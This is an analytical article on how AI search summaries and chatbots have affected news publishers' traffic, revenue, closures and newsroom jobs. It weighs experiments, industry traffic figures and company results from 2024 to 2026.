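The gap looks smaller when measured by total visits. The records contain 168,111 visits from ChatGPT across 409,133 sessions, or 0.41 visits per session, compared with 0.51 per query for Google. Either a few ChatGPT sessions led to a great many visits, or the records missed some sessions. Missing sessions probably explain at least part of the difference between the two measures, because the researchers had to reconstruct sessions from technical traces that don't capture all use.

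Sites that depend on advertising also received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, by 27.5 percentage points. Reference sites, academic sites and software tools received larger shares. This is bad for newspapers that depend on advertising, although Shi and colleagues did not report a separate effect on visits to news sites.

Publishers could lose more from the Google searches that people stop making. At 0.51 visits per query, other websites lose about one visit for every two searches that ChatGPT replaces, minus any visits ChatGPT sends them. Shi and colleagues tried to measure this loss in two ways.

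They first followed 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly and compared them with households that began later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose by about nine a week in the first month and then declined. After 20 to 30 weeks, they were about 14 a week (39%) below the earlier level. But people choose when to start using ChatGPT, so the later decline may have little to do with it. For example, someone looking for a job may use both ChatGPT and search engines heavily for a month and then need neither.

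The second comparison used 5 February 2025, the date OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini. They found no detectable overall change in conventional searches, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week either way. An earlier draft found a 9.4% reduction, according to PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT search access cuts traditional search*.

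Households that had previously searched little did cut back, by 3.7 searches a week, or about 36%. This drop is hard to interpret because their recorded use of ChatGPT rose by only about one session every nine weeks, and one session could hardly have replaced the more than thirty searches they cut in that time. The records probably miss much of the activity of people without accounts, but the result still needs confirming with better data. For now, the evidence that ChatGPT sends few visits is much stronger than the evidence on how many Google visits it displaces.

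### Google's reply

Google says that its AI features increase searching. It also argues that the links in overviews lead people to useful pages and that the resulting visits are worth more. Reid, its head of search, has called these visits "higher-quality clicks". Another executive, Nick Fox, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

Agarwal and Sen tested the claim about quality. If overviews mostly eliminated visits from people who would have glanced at a page and left, the remaining visits should be better on average. The researchers measured how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between people who saw overviews and people who didn't. The visits publishers lost were apparently about as good as the ones they kept. These measures don't include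 purchases or subscriptions, so visits after an overview could still be worth more to a publisher.

The links inside overviews did not make up for the loss. Agarwal and Sen wrote in August 2026 that these links produced about 8% of all clicks, and the 39.8% fall already takes those clicks into account.

The claim about extra searching is harder to test. People who saw overviews made five more searches in two weeks than people who didn't, but the margin of error was about 17, so there could have been a real increase. Any increase was not enough to help websites during the experiment, because the total of 51 clicks per person already includes clicks from extra searches. To make up for the lower click rate reported in the April draft, people would have had to search about 23% more.

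Overviews might still encourage people to search more over several years. Google's total number of searches is growing quickly, and if it grows enough, websites could receive more visits than before even though each search sends fewer. But that increase would not show that overviews had helped publishers, because searches could be growing for other reasons, in which case publishers would have received even more visits without overviews.

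Outside estimates of the trend conflict. Up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But the marketing firm Semrush found that among search terms with AI Overviews, the share of zero-click searches fell from more than 45% to 38% during 2025, as reported in AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*. People may have learned to use the links, or Google may have extended overviews to subjects on which people click more. Publishers' page views from Google Search fell 34% in a year, according to figures from the analytics firm Chartbeat in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), but these totals don't isolate the effect of AI.

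Google could settle much of this by hiding overviews from a random sample of its users for a year and publishing how many searches those users made and how many outside sites they visited.

### Why Reddit may have gained

Zhang and colleagues found that AI Overviews appeared to benefit the discussion site Reddit. Google excludes Reddit communities with sexual content from overviews but still lists them in ordinary search results, so the researchers used them as a control group for general-audience communities. In August 2024 Google extended overviews to six more countries, including Britain and India. Daily comments in the general-audience communities then rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

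Zhang and colleagues explain this by the kind of question people ask. A summary can fully answer "What is the capital of France?", but someone who wants to know what it is like to live in Paris may prefer a long discussion among people who do. Comments increased 2.3 times as much in communities devoted to opinions and experience as in those devoted to facts. After Google introduced AI Mode, this advantage disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of people commenting. The researchers think people had begun asking follow-up questions in AI Mode instead of going to Reddit.

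Reddit's experience may tell us little about visits to newspapers. Comments are a poor measure of visits because most people who read a discussion never write in it. A site could lose many silent readers while its regular members wrote more. Adult communities may also be a poor guide to what would have happened in the others without overviews, since anything else that drew people to ordinary discussions after August 2024 would look like an effect of overviews. American users had also been seeing overviews for three months by then.

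Reddit also has an unusual position in Google's results. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that it often isn't among the top ordinary results, but that overviews cite it frequently, following an agreement to share its data with Google. An overview can give Reddit a prominent link it didn't have before, while pushing down the link of a newspaper that already ranks first.

Much of what reporters establish is simple fact, such as a 5–4 vote, which a summary can pass on without losing anything. A long investigation or a well-written column may lose fewer visits, because people get something from reading it that a summary can't give them.

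### How far the results apply to news

None of the three main studies measures news sites separately. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to websites of every kind, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied an encyclopedia, and Shi and colleagues compared referrals across the whole web. The effect on newspapers could be larger or smaller than any of their figures.

The effect may be smaller because overviews were rare on searches about current events, appearing for only 8.1% of trending topics in Grossman and colleagues' data. If each of those overviews removed 40% of clicks, publishers would lose about 3% of their visits from such searches. Many people also reach a newspaper by typing its name into Google, and the experiment found no clear effect on those searches. Visits from background questions are more at risk, because somebody who asks what a politician is known for will nearly always see an overview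 and may no longer open a newspaper's profile from last year.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the only experiment here that directly concerns news. It studied 37,561 people who used the search box on The Washington Post's own website in the autumn of 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five of the newspaper's articles. They opened 18% fewer articles per search than the other readers, so the answers did replace some reading. But they also searched 29% more often and opened 6% more articles in total.

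This is the pattern Google describes, in which better answers lead to enough extra searching to make up for the lost clicks. It worked for the Post because every follow-up search ran in its own archive and offered the reader more of its articles. On Google, the next search may lead to a competitor or to another answer that the reader doesn't click past. Lee and colleagues warn that extra searching on outside services may increase use of those services without bringing publishers more readers.

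## From lost visits to lost revenue

Publishers' traffic records show a bigger loss than the experiments on AI Overviews would predict. Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than in July 2025, according to Chartbeat figures in Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. That fall was twice as steep as the previous year's. But the large publishers that have reported results since then lost a much smaller share of their income, and some earned more.

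### What the traffic figures count

The 40% covers only readers who came from Google Search. During 2025, page views from Google Search fell by about a third, but Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) put the fall in total page views at 6% across the sites that use its software. The firm considers that drop normal, because elections in the United States, India, Britain and elsewhere had made 2024 an unusually busy year for news.

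Chartbeat says that other sources of traffic are filling the gap. At news sites, the share of page views from readers who clicked through from another page on the same site rose from about 38% to 41%. Most of that rise comes from the 6% drop in total page views, which would lift the share to 40.4% even if the number of these clicks stayed the same. Visits from emails, apps and private messages did grow, from 7% of traffic to 10%.

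The size of the decline also depends on the starting month. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google's referrals to publishers fell 33% in the year to November 2025 but were only 21% lower than in May 2023. Referrals must therefore have been about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023, although AI Overviews had already been running in the United States for six months. November 2024 is a poor baseline because the US presidential election took place that month.

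The same problem affects a chart that Flynn and Fischer published from the data firm Similarweb. It shows American traffic to top news sites from all sources, not just search, falling 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The chart's unit is unclear. 68 million is too small to be a monthly total, because USA TODAY Co. alone reports 161 million unique visitors a month. The figures may be averages per site or per day.

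Other Similarweb data suggest a much milder decline. Google traffic to the 40,000 largest websites in the United States fell 2.5% in 2025, Press Gazette reported. Newspapers lost 11%, while "world news and media" sites gained 4%. Chartbeat recorded a 38% fall in American traffic from Google that year, according to Digiday's *The anatomy of the publishers' SEO dilemma* (2026). Similarweb estimates visits from outside, so Chartbeat is probably more accurate about the sites it covers, but Chartbeat's customers aren't a random sample of publishers. Google's head of search has said that total click volume is "relatively stable". That could be true of the web as a whole even while news publishers lose a large part of their share.

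Some companies have published their own figures. Google referrals to Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, fell about 37% in the third quarter of 2026, after a 23% fall a year earlier, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). Together, the two falls cut referrals by about 51%. Ziff Davis mostly publishes product reviews and coverage of technology and games, so its losses may be a poor guide to a newspaper's.

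### Small publishers lost the most

Chartbeat also found that smaller sites lost a larger share of their search traffic. The drop was 22% at sites with more than 100,000 page views a day, 47% at those with 10,000 to 100,000, and 60% at those with 1,000 to 10,000. Axios describes these as losses over two years, but Chartbeat's report labels them year-on-year, so the period they cover is unclear.

Chartbeat says this is because readers know the large publishers by name and go to them directly. One of the Daily Mail's staff, for example, told a Digiday conference that the paper gets most of its readers that way, and that most of its search traffic comes from people who typed its name into Google. Its owner has told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, as reported in Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*.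 A publisher can see a drop that large on some searches and still keep most of its readers.

A small-town paper has fewer such readers to fall back on, but it may also have little advertising income to lose. A site with 5,000 page views a day gets about 1.8 million a year. At an assumed rate of $15 per thousand views, it earns about $27,000 a year from advertising, probably less than a reporter's salary. If 40% of its views come from search and it loses 60% of those search views, its advertising income falls by about $6,600. Losing people who would have become subscribers could cost it more.

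### What a lost visit is worth

Advertisers usually pay a rate per thousand views, known as CPM, which depends on who the viewers are. Mike Reed, chief executive of USA TODAY Co., called search visitors the company's lowest-value users by CPM. Axios's co-founder argues in VandeHei (2026), *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, that search visitors are worth more than visitors from X or Facebook because they want something specific. Both could be right, since a search visitor may be worth more than a visitor from Facebook but less than a regular reader who goes straight to the home page.

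The effect on subscriptions takes longer to appear. Existing subscribers keep paying when Google sends fewer new visitors, so a publisher can report record subscription income while the number of people who might subscribe next year is shrinking. Print income doesn't depend on clicks, though it is falling for reasons that predate AI answer engines.

A publisher's income doesn't always fall with its search traffic. AI is reducing search traffic to Wirecutter, the New York Times's product-review site, which earns a commission when readers buy what it recommends. Yet those commissions rose in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026).

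### Explainers and breaking news

*US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026) reports on an analysis by Define Media Group, which manages search traffic for large American publishers. The analysis suggests that traffic losses depend heavily on the type of story. Clicks from Google Search to 64 publishers fell 16% when AI Overviews launched in spring 2024 and never recovered. After a further drop in 2025, they were 42% below their pre-launch level. Define then looked more closely at 15 national and local brands.

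| Traffic from Google to 15 publishers | Change since November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Breaking news, all Google services | +103% |
| Breaking news, from Discover | +168% |
| Breaking news, from web search | +2% |
| Breaking news, from Google News | −7% |
| Explainers, how-to guides and reviews, from search | −40% |
| Topic pages and other landing pages | −48% |
| Home pages | −19% |

Breaking news gained readers mainly through Discover, a feed of stories that Google chooses for people on their phones without a search. Traffic from web search rose only 2%, which is still respectable because the comparison month included a presidential election. MediaPost's *AI Winks At News* quotes Define's explanation that Google had so far kept AI Overviews away from the "Top Stories" box, where breaking news appears. That fits Grossman and colleagues' finding that overviews were rare on trending topics. Define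 published its analysis in March 2026, before Google merged AI Overviews with AI Mode, so the protection may not have lasted.

Discover is also a risky replacement for search. Most of its growth came after Google changed its ranking system in December 2025, and another change in February 2026 reversed some of it. Across Chartbeat's much larger group of publishers, page views from Discover fell 16% during 2025.

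Explainers have clearly lost more than breaking news. A survey of publishers by the trade group Digital Content Next points the same way, with Google referrals falling by 7% at news brands and 14% at other publishers over eight weeks in May and June 2025 (The Desk, 2025). But none of these figures separate original stories from copies. Breaking news includes dozens of rewrites of the same announcement, while an investigation that took six months may not count as breaking news. A report of a council's vote to close a library could start as breaking news, but a resident who looks for it three weeks later might get an AI summary instead.

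Original reporting can suffer even if its own traffic holds up, because income from other articles helps pay for it. Suppose a newspaper's explainers bring in $600,000 a year and cost $200,000 to produce, and the surplus pays for four investigative reporters at $100,000 each. If income from explainers falls 40%, the surplus drops to $160,000, and the paper can afford one reporter and part of another.

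Publishers could also respond by doing more original work. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a Reuters Institute survey of 280 media leaders in 51 countries, who expected search traffic to fall another 43% within three years and planned to concentrate on original reporting and video. That plan makes sense if summaries have already taken the readers of explainers. But a newsroom can increase its share of reporters while shrinking its staff, for example by moving half its explainer writers to reporting and dismissing the rest.

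### A worked example

Suppose a publisher gets 40% of its visits from search, and 42% of those come from searches on which Google would show an overview. Suppose also that the overview removes 38% of clicks, as in the April draft of Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The publisher then loses about 16% of its search visits (0.42 × 0.38), or about 6% of all its visits (0.40 × 0.16).

The first two numbers are assumptions. Agarwal and Sen's participants saw overviews on about 41% of searches, but that covers all searches, and the share for news may be lower. Similarweb estimated that Google supplied 35.5% of The New York Times's traffic, down from 44% three years earlier. At 565 British and American news sites, search and Discover accounted for 19% of traffic in July 2025, according to Chartbeat data reported by Search Engine Roundtable. Chartbeat's figure is probably lower than Similarweb's because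 Chartbeat counts page views. If a reader arrives from Google and opens two more pages, Chartbeat counts one view from search and two from the site's own links.

The result changes a lot with different assumptions. Rijo (2026), in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*, reports that People Inc., which owns People, Allrecipes and Investopedia, puts the "penetration" of AI Overviews at 82%, presumably the share of relevant searches that show one. Ahrefs' *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* estimates a larger loss per search. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, looked only at top-ranked pages and compared different sets of search terms, so its estimate is weaker evidence than the experiment's.

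| Assumptions | Search visits lost | All visits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 16% | 6% |
| Search supplies 19% of visits | 16% | 3% |
| Overviews on 82% of searches | 31% | 12% |
| Overviews remove 58% of clicks | 24% | 10% |
| Overviews on 82% of searches and remove 58% of clicks | 48% | 19% |

Suppose the publisher gets 25% of its revenue from online advertising, 35% from digital subscriptions and 40% from print and other sources. If every visit brings in the same advertising revenue, losing 6.4% of visits costs the publisher 1.6% of its total revenue. If a third of new subscribers first arrive through search, 16% fewer search visits mean 5.3% fewer new subscribers. If a quarter of subscribers cancel each year, the publisher has only about 1.3% fewer subscribers after the first year, but the gap eventually grows to 5.3%, which lowers total revenue by 1.9%. In the long run, the publisher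 loses about 3.5% of its revenue from both effects.

If the publisher instead lost 40% of its search visits, as Chartbeat's publishers did, the same calculation would give a long-run loss of 8.7%. That would hurt a newspaper with a thin profit margin, though it is far less than the 40% drop in search visits.

### Why visits fell 40% and not 16%

AI Overviews probably explain less of the 40% fall than the example suggests. The 16% is the loss compared with having no overviews, but Google was already showing them in July 2025. If they appeared on 20% of searches then and 42% a year later, the increase would have cut search visits by only 9%. Other causes would have had to remove about a third of the remaining visits. Even if Google had gone from no overviews to one on every search, the 38% loss of clicks would be slightly less than the whole fall.

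Overviews may now reduce visits more than they did in the experiment. Ahrefs' estimate of the clicks lost by top-ranked pages rose from 34.5% to 58%. People may have got used to stopping at the summary, or Google's summaries may have improved.

AI Mode may have contributed too. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who used it made about a third fewer clicks per search than people using ordinary Google. *Google may buy publishers time* (Buttle, 2026) reports a smaller difference in a British survey, where 37% of people said they would click on at least one news or media link in AI Mode, compared with 41% for Google without a summary and 26% for ChatGPT. These are stated intentions, and people may click less than they say. Google merged AI Mode with AI Overviews only around the end of Chartbeat's period, so the merger can't explain much of the 40%.

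Some people now take their questions to chatbots, which supply less than 1% of publishers' page views. Google searches were growing quickly in 2026, so ChatGPT was not visibly reducing Google's overall use. But it could still have taken a large share of the questions that used to lead people to news sites without this showing in the total.

Publishers also lose visits when their search rankings fall, whether or not people read AI answers. Digiday reported that 63% of top American news publishers became less visible in search after Google's December 2025 update. A newspaper that drops from second place to ninth loses most of its clicks with or without an AI overview. Google also shows more videos and forum discussions than it used to, which push news links down the page.

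A quiet year for news is a less likely explanation, because the football World Cup was on in July 2026 and Chartbeat had expected a busy year for publishers. The fall wasn't universal. PPC Land reported that in the second quarter of 2026, search's share of publishers' page views rose from 41% to 48% in Africa but fell by five percentage points in Latin America, Southeast Asia and Southern Europe. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 40% to AI answers.

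### Publishers' results in late 2026

Five large companies reported third-quarter 2026 results that can be compared with their traffic. Changes are from the same quarter a year earlier unless the table gives another period.

| Company | Traffic | Total revenue | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | Google referrals −37% | −5.6% | Advertising and performance marketing −7.7% |
| USA TODAY Co. | Unique visitors −14% | −7.4% | Indirect digital advertising −32% |
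| People Inc. | Visits to main sites −26% | −5% | Digital advertising −8%, print −16% |
| The New York Times | Google's share of visits down from 44% to 35.5% over three years | +9.7% | Digital-only subscription revenue +14.6% |
| News Corp | Not given | +6% | Profit of its News Media division −40% |

USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, shows the clearest link between search and lost income. Its indirect digital advertising, which other companies sell on its behalf and which depends on visitors from search, fell to a rate of about $100 million a year. That is a loss of roughly $12 million a quarter, or about 30% of the company's total revenue decline of about $41 million. Search explains only part of this loss, since the company also blamed the departure of an advertising partner and a new Google rule against sites that interfere with the browser's back button. Print and commercial businesses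 declined most, and digital-only subscription revenue grew, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026).

At People Inc., visits to the main sites fell three times as fast as digital advertising revenue. If all of that advertising ran on those sites, each visit earned about 24% more than a year earlier, perhaps because the lost visits were the least valuable. Total digital revenue rose by 2%, but only because Apple News, AI companies and other partners paid more to use its articles. Without that licensing income, digital revenue would have fallen by about 5%. Print revenue fell the most, by $25 million.

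The New York Times is the best example of a publisher that has grown while Google sent it a smaller share of its readers. It had 12.4% more digital-only subscribers than a year earlier (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers in third quarter*), and Press.pl's *"The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów* (2026) reports its total revenue. It might have grown faster with more visits from Google, so its success doesn't show that losing search traffic is harmless. Few newspapers could copy it, since its subscribers also pay for games, recipes and product reviews.

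News Corp grew as a group, but profit at the division that includes many of its newspapers fell to $18 million. The group also owns book publishers and property websites, so its overall results can look healthy even when a newsroom is under pressure.

These are all large companies that report to shareholders. Most of the publishers in Chartbeat's smallest group, where search traffic fell 60%, never publish their accounts, so the link between visits and revenue is hardest to see at the papers most likely to have the only reporter at an event.

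## Whether newsrooms have shrunk because of AI answers

More American counties lost their last source of local news in the past year than in any other recent year. But American newspapers have been closing and cutting staff for two decades, so the latest losses are evidence that AI answers contributed only if they exceed what would have happened without them.

### Two decades of closures

The main count of local news outlets comes from Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, whose researchers track outlets county by county. They combine records from press associations, industry groups and the government, then check by hand that each outlet consistently publishes original local stories (Metzger 2025, *The State of Local News 2025*).

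By October 2026, 238 counties were news deserts, meaning they had no professional, locally based source of news. That was 26 more than a year earlier, the largest rise in at least five years, according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026). The latest report also covers commercial television newsrooms for the first time, according to the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). That change can't explain the increase, because counting more kinds of outlet can only reduce the number of counties with none.

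| | 2005 | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| News deserts | Just over 150 | 212 | 238 |
| Daily newspapers | 1,566 | 937 | Nearly 900 |
| All newspapers | 8,891 | 5,419 | About 5,400 |
| Newspapers closed or merged since the previous report | – | 148 | 170 |

The total number of newspapers barely changed between the last two reports, although 170 disappeared, probably because some new ones opened and the researchers found others they had missed.

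*Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* (Fischer, 2026) points out that the 170 newspaper losses are 15% more than in the previous report. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Local News Initiative, 2026) dates them to between July 2025 and August 2026. Over those roughly 14 months, nearly three papers were lost each week, a yearly rate of 2.7% of the papers that were left. Between 2005 and 2025, the number of newspapers fell by an average of 2.4% a year, after counting new ones. Closures have therefore sped up since the year before, but they are close to their long-run pace.

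The jump in news deserts looks more like a break with the past, since the number had risen by only six the year before. But a single owner can create several deserts at once, because a county becomes a desert when its last outlet closes, and more than 1,500 counties had just one in 2025. Illinois accounted for 30 of the 170 losses, and Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen papers there in June 2026.

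Most of the decline also came too early for AI to have caused it. By October 2024, five months after Google launched AI Overviews, about 3,300 papers had disappeared, according to Axios' *Most U.S. counties have little to no local news sources* (2024). The two reports since then add 318. Even if AI answers had caused all of those losses, they would explain only about 9% of the newspapers lost since 2005.

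Online readership has fallen too. *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (Editor and Publisher, 2026) reports a 50% drop in digital traffic to local newspapers' websites. The drop took four years, according to the Japanese trade press (久遠, *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合*, 2026). Metzger had already found that traffic to 100 of the largest papers fell more than 40% over the four years to 2025. AI Overviews existed for only the last part of that period.

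### Newspaper jobs

Employment is a better measure than the number of titles, because reporting depends more on people. Newspapers lost 73% of their jobs between 2005 and Medill's 2024 report, an average of about 7% a year. They lost another 7% in the year before the 2025 report, roughly the first year of AI Overviews. The number of journalists across all media shrank at a similar rate.

If AI answers had caused a large extra loss in that first year, the rate should have risen above 7%, unless an older cause had eased at the same time. But Google probably showed overviews on fewer searches then than it does now, and newsrooms don't cut staff as soon as visits fall. So the figures are better evidence against a large early effect than against one in 2026.

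Poynter (2025) reports that newspapers have lost more than 270,000 jobs in two decades, a total that includes printers, drivers and advertising salespeople as well as journalists. Newspapers now employ about 12,000 journalists, or 29% of the nearly 42,000 working in the country, according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station My Rewind 93.5 (*Newspapers closing news deserts growing for beleaguered news industry*). Two decades ago the share was 71%.

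The previous section's example gives a rough idea of how much AI might add to job losses. In that example, a publisher with the assumed mix of income lost about 3.5% of its revenue in the long run because of AI Overviews. If it cut staff in proportion, it would lose about 3.5% of its jobs, half the share the industry has lost in an average year since 2005. A loss of that size would matter to a newsroom but would be hard to see in national totals.

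### Why small papers close

The ten largest companies owned less than 10% of the newspapers lost in the latest period, Fischer reports. Midsize private chains owned more than 40%, and smaller independent owners had about a third. The year before, companies with five or fewer papers accounted for half of the 136 closures, and investment firms owned only eight of the papers that closed, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025). Most of the papers that disappear are weeklies, which tend to depend on print.

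Print has become much less profitable. The price of newsprint rose nearly 18% in a year, about five times the rate of inflation, and by April 2026 the United States had only one producer left. The Local News Initiative also cites a forecast that newspaper revenue would fall about 5% in 2026, largely because of weak print advertising and slower growth in digital income. AI answers didn't cause the rise in newsprint prices, though they may be part of the reason digital growth slowed.

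The owners Metzger describes gave other reasons for closing. The owners of four Minnesota papers said the papers' combined revenue was less than their expenses. The owners of the Wasatch Wave in Utah retired after the paper had run for 136 years. In Iowa, the Aurelia Star shut after the county board voted to stop publishing official notices in it.

In July 2025 Congress, for political reasons, withdrew more than $1 billion it had set aside for public broadcasting, which ended federal funding for local NPR and PBS stations. Signals from the 342 public stations that Medill tracks reach 82% of news deserts. The cut can't explain newspaper closures, but it could reduce the number of journalists at about the same time as AI answers spread.

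It may be impossible to say which of these causes closed a particular paper. Suppose a weekly makes a profit of $15,000 a year. It then loses $8,000 in print advertising, pays $6,000 more for newsprint and loses $6,600 in online advertising because fewer people arrive from search. It now loses $5,600 a year, so the owner closes it. If any one of the three changes had not happened, the paper would still have made a small profit. The owner could truthfully blame print advertising, newsprint or search, and three researchers, each studying a different cause, could each attribute the closure to the one they studied.

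### What owners say about layoffs

In September 2026 the newspaper chain McClatchy laid off more than 90 journalists at the Miami Herald, The Kansas City Star and more than a dozen other outlets. An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that AI was not the reason and cited "business performance in some areas".

At a staff meeting two months later, executives said that paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and that unique visitors were down 39%. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports these figures from a recording. If answer engines took many of those visitors, the layoffs could have been about both business performance and AI. McClatchy also has heavy debts and has cut costs aggressively since the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought it in 2020.

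McClatchy also plans to give routine work to AI agents and has launched lifestyle websites that carry AI-generated articles. Its chief operating officer said the plan would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". A publisher could replace staff with software even if every reader still clicked through to its site, so a layoff "because of AI" may have nothing to do with answer engines.

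Owners' explanations for newsroom cuts deserve limited weight, whether or not they blame AI. A publisher that is suing an AI company or negotiating a licence with one has a reason to blame AI for its losses, while a company asking its remaining staff to work with AI has a reason to name another cause. Blaming a new technology is also easier than admitting to bad management, and few owners can know what their revenue would have been without answer engines.

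### How large publishers responded before AI Overviews

In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) used data on websites and job advertisements to study what publishers did at 30 large news sites, including CNN, The New York Times, the BBC and ESPN. Their main analysis runs from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to May 2024. They ended it there to keep the launch of AI Overviews from distorting the results, so the study can't show whether AI Overviews led publishers to employ fewer reporters.

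About 75% of the 30 publisher sites used their robots.txt files to block a crawler connected to OpenAI at some point, starting in mid-2023. The share was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among large retailers.

Publishers began blocking at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare those that had just started with those that hadn't yet started or never did. They used three sources of traffic data to estimate how blocking affected weekly visits over the first six weeks. SimilarWeb and Semrush estimate visits to a site, and Comscore records the browsing of a panel of American households.

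| Traffic data | Estimated change in visits after blocking | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The three estimates agree closely, but two of the ranges include zero. Comscore's figure is the most useful for ruling out the possibility that the sites lost visits from crawlers rather than people, but it is also the least precise. When Zhao and Berman followed the sites for longer, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero after about 20 weeks. Semrush's data for the 500 largest news sites showed a smaller and uncertain fall at sites ranked 51 to 100, and no fall at lower-ranked sites.

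Zhao and Berman tested the result in several ways. Sites that later blocked crawlers had not already been losing visits faster than the others. The fall largely disappeared when the researchers assigned random blocking dates. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 made no other change to robots.txt around that time, and the other five did not change their rules for the main search crawlers.

The explanation they favour is that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. This is hard to reconcile with the dates. Blocking a training crawler in 2023 couldn't change a model that was already in use, and ChatGPT Search did not launch until October 2024. It seems unlikely that chatbots influenced news reading enough in 2023 to reduce a publisher's visits by 7% within six weeks. Only six of the 30 sites never blocked, so an unusually good season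 at one or two of them could also have affected the comparison. The study gives publishers a reason to be cautious about blocking, but it doesn't establish that blocking reduces their readership by 7%.

Publishers also changed their pages. Compared with large retail sites, news sites gained 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50% more advertising and tracking components. The number of sections marked as articles fell by 31%, though this result is less certain. Publishers added text pages no faster than before. Zhao and Berman see this as a move towards richer material that a language model can't easily copy. That may be partly right, since the number of image files grew substantially. But interactive elements also include subscription forms, and more advertising code does not make the journalism richer.

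To measure hiring, the researchers counted job postings each month and compared editorial postings with all others at the same publishers. Both declined after the pandemic, but editorial postings declined more slowly. After November 2022, the number of editorial postings rose by about 7.6 relative to the others.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares changes in the number of job advertisements, not percentage changes. Suppose a publisher advertised 10 editorial jobs and 40 other jobs each month, then halved both. It would advertise 5 fewer editorial jobs and 20 fewer other jobs, which this method would count as a relative gain of 15 for editorial jobs. The editorial share of all postings is a better measure, and it did not fall either.

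Zhao and Berman found that large publishers did not single out editorial hiring for cuts before AI Overviews, which is some evidence against early fears that chatbots would quickly replace journalists. But a publisher could still have cut editorial hiring sharply if it cut other hiring at least as much. The editorial category also includes content specialists and technical writers, who may never interview anyone. And job advertisements don't show how many jobs remain, because a publisher can advertise for one reporter in the month it dismisses ten.

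Until May 2024, the decline in traffic was mostly in direct visits, while visits from search held steady. After that, both fell. This change is consistent with the results of experiments on AI Overviews, although Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024.

### Better measures than closures

Closures are a poor measure of how much original reporting a country produces. A count of closures leaves out McClatchy's dismissal of more than 90 journalists, because its papers still publish. It also includes weeklies that mostly reprinted press releases, even though the public may lose very little reporting when one shuts.

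The Southern Illinoisan is still open too, but it has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined, according to the Local News Initiative. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, said that in remote counties "no one's getting there routinely". An answer engine may find no more about a county board meeting in one of those counties than it would if the paper had closed.

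The number of outlets can also grow without adding reporting. Metzger counted more than 11,000 local sites run by the company Patch, but only 535 offered original local reporting. Almost all the rest collected other people's news. Fischer cites earlier research that found television stations repeating each other's content in 39% of American markets. The 2026 report therefore counts the 678 newsrooms rather than the stations, since some stations share a newsroom.

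The number of reporters is a better measure. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) estimates that the United States has 7.8 full-time-equivalent local journalists for every 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. At that rate a county of 20,000 people would have between one and two. About 70% of counties are below the average. The index is much newer than the 2002 figure, so this 81% fall is probably less exact than it sounds.

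Counting what reporters cover is better still. In the same index, nearly 77% of counties had no local education coverage from January to March 2026, and 76% had none on health. Medill counts only about 8% of counties as news deserts, so most counties without education coverage still have a local news source.

Researchers could go further by counting original stories per outlet. They would have to remove agency copy, press releases and rewrites, then check which remaining stories contain a previously unpublished fact. They could also randomly sample council meetings and court hearings from public calendars and record how many had a reporter present. For the library vote, they would look for a story that explained why the member changed sides, because the minutes already give the count.

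### How to separate AI from the older decline

A good study would compare newsrooms that had a lot to lose from AI answers with similar newsrooms that had little to lose. Researchers could measure each paper's exposure before May 2024 by the share of its revenue that depended on search and how many of those searches would now show an AI answer. They would then count its reporters and original stories for several years before and after the launch.

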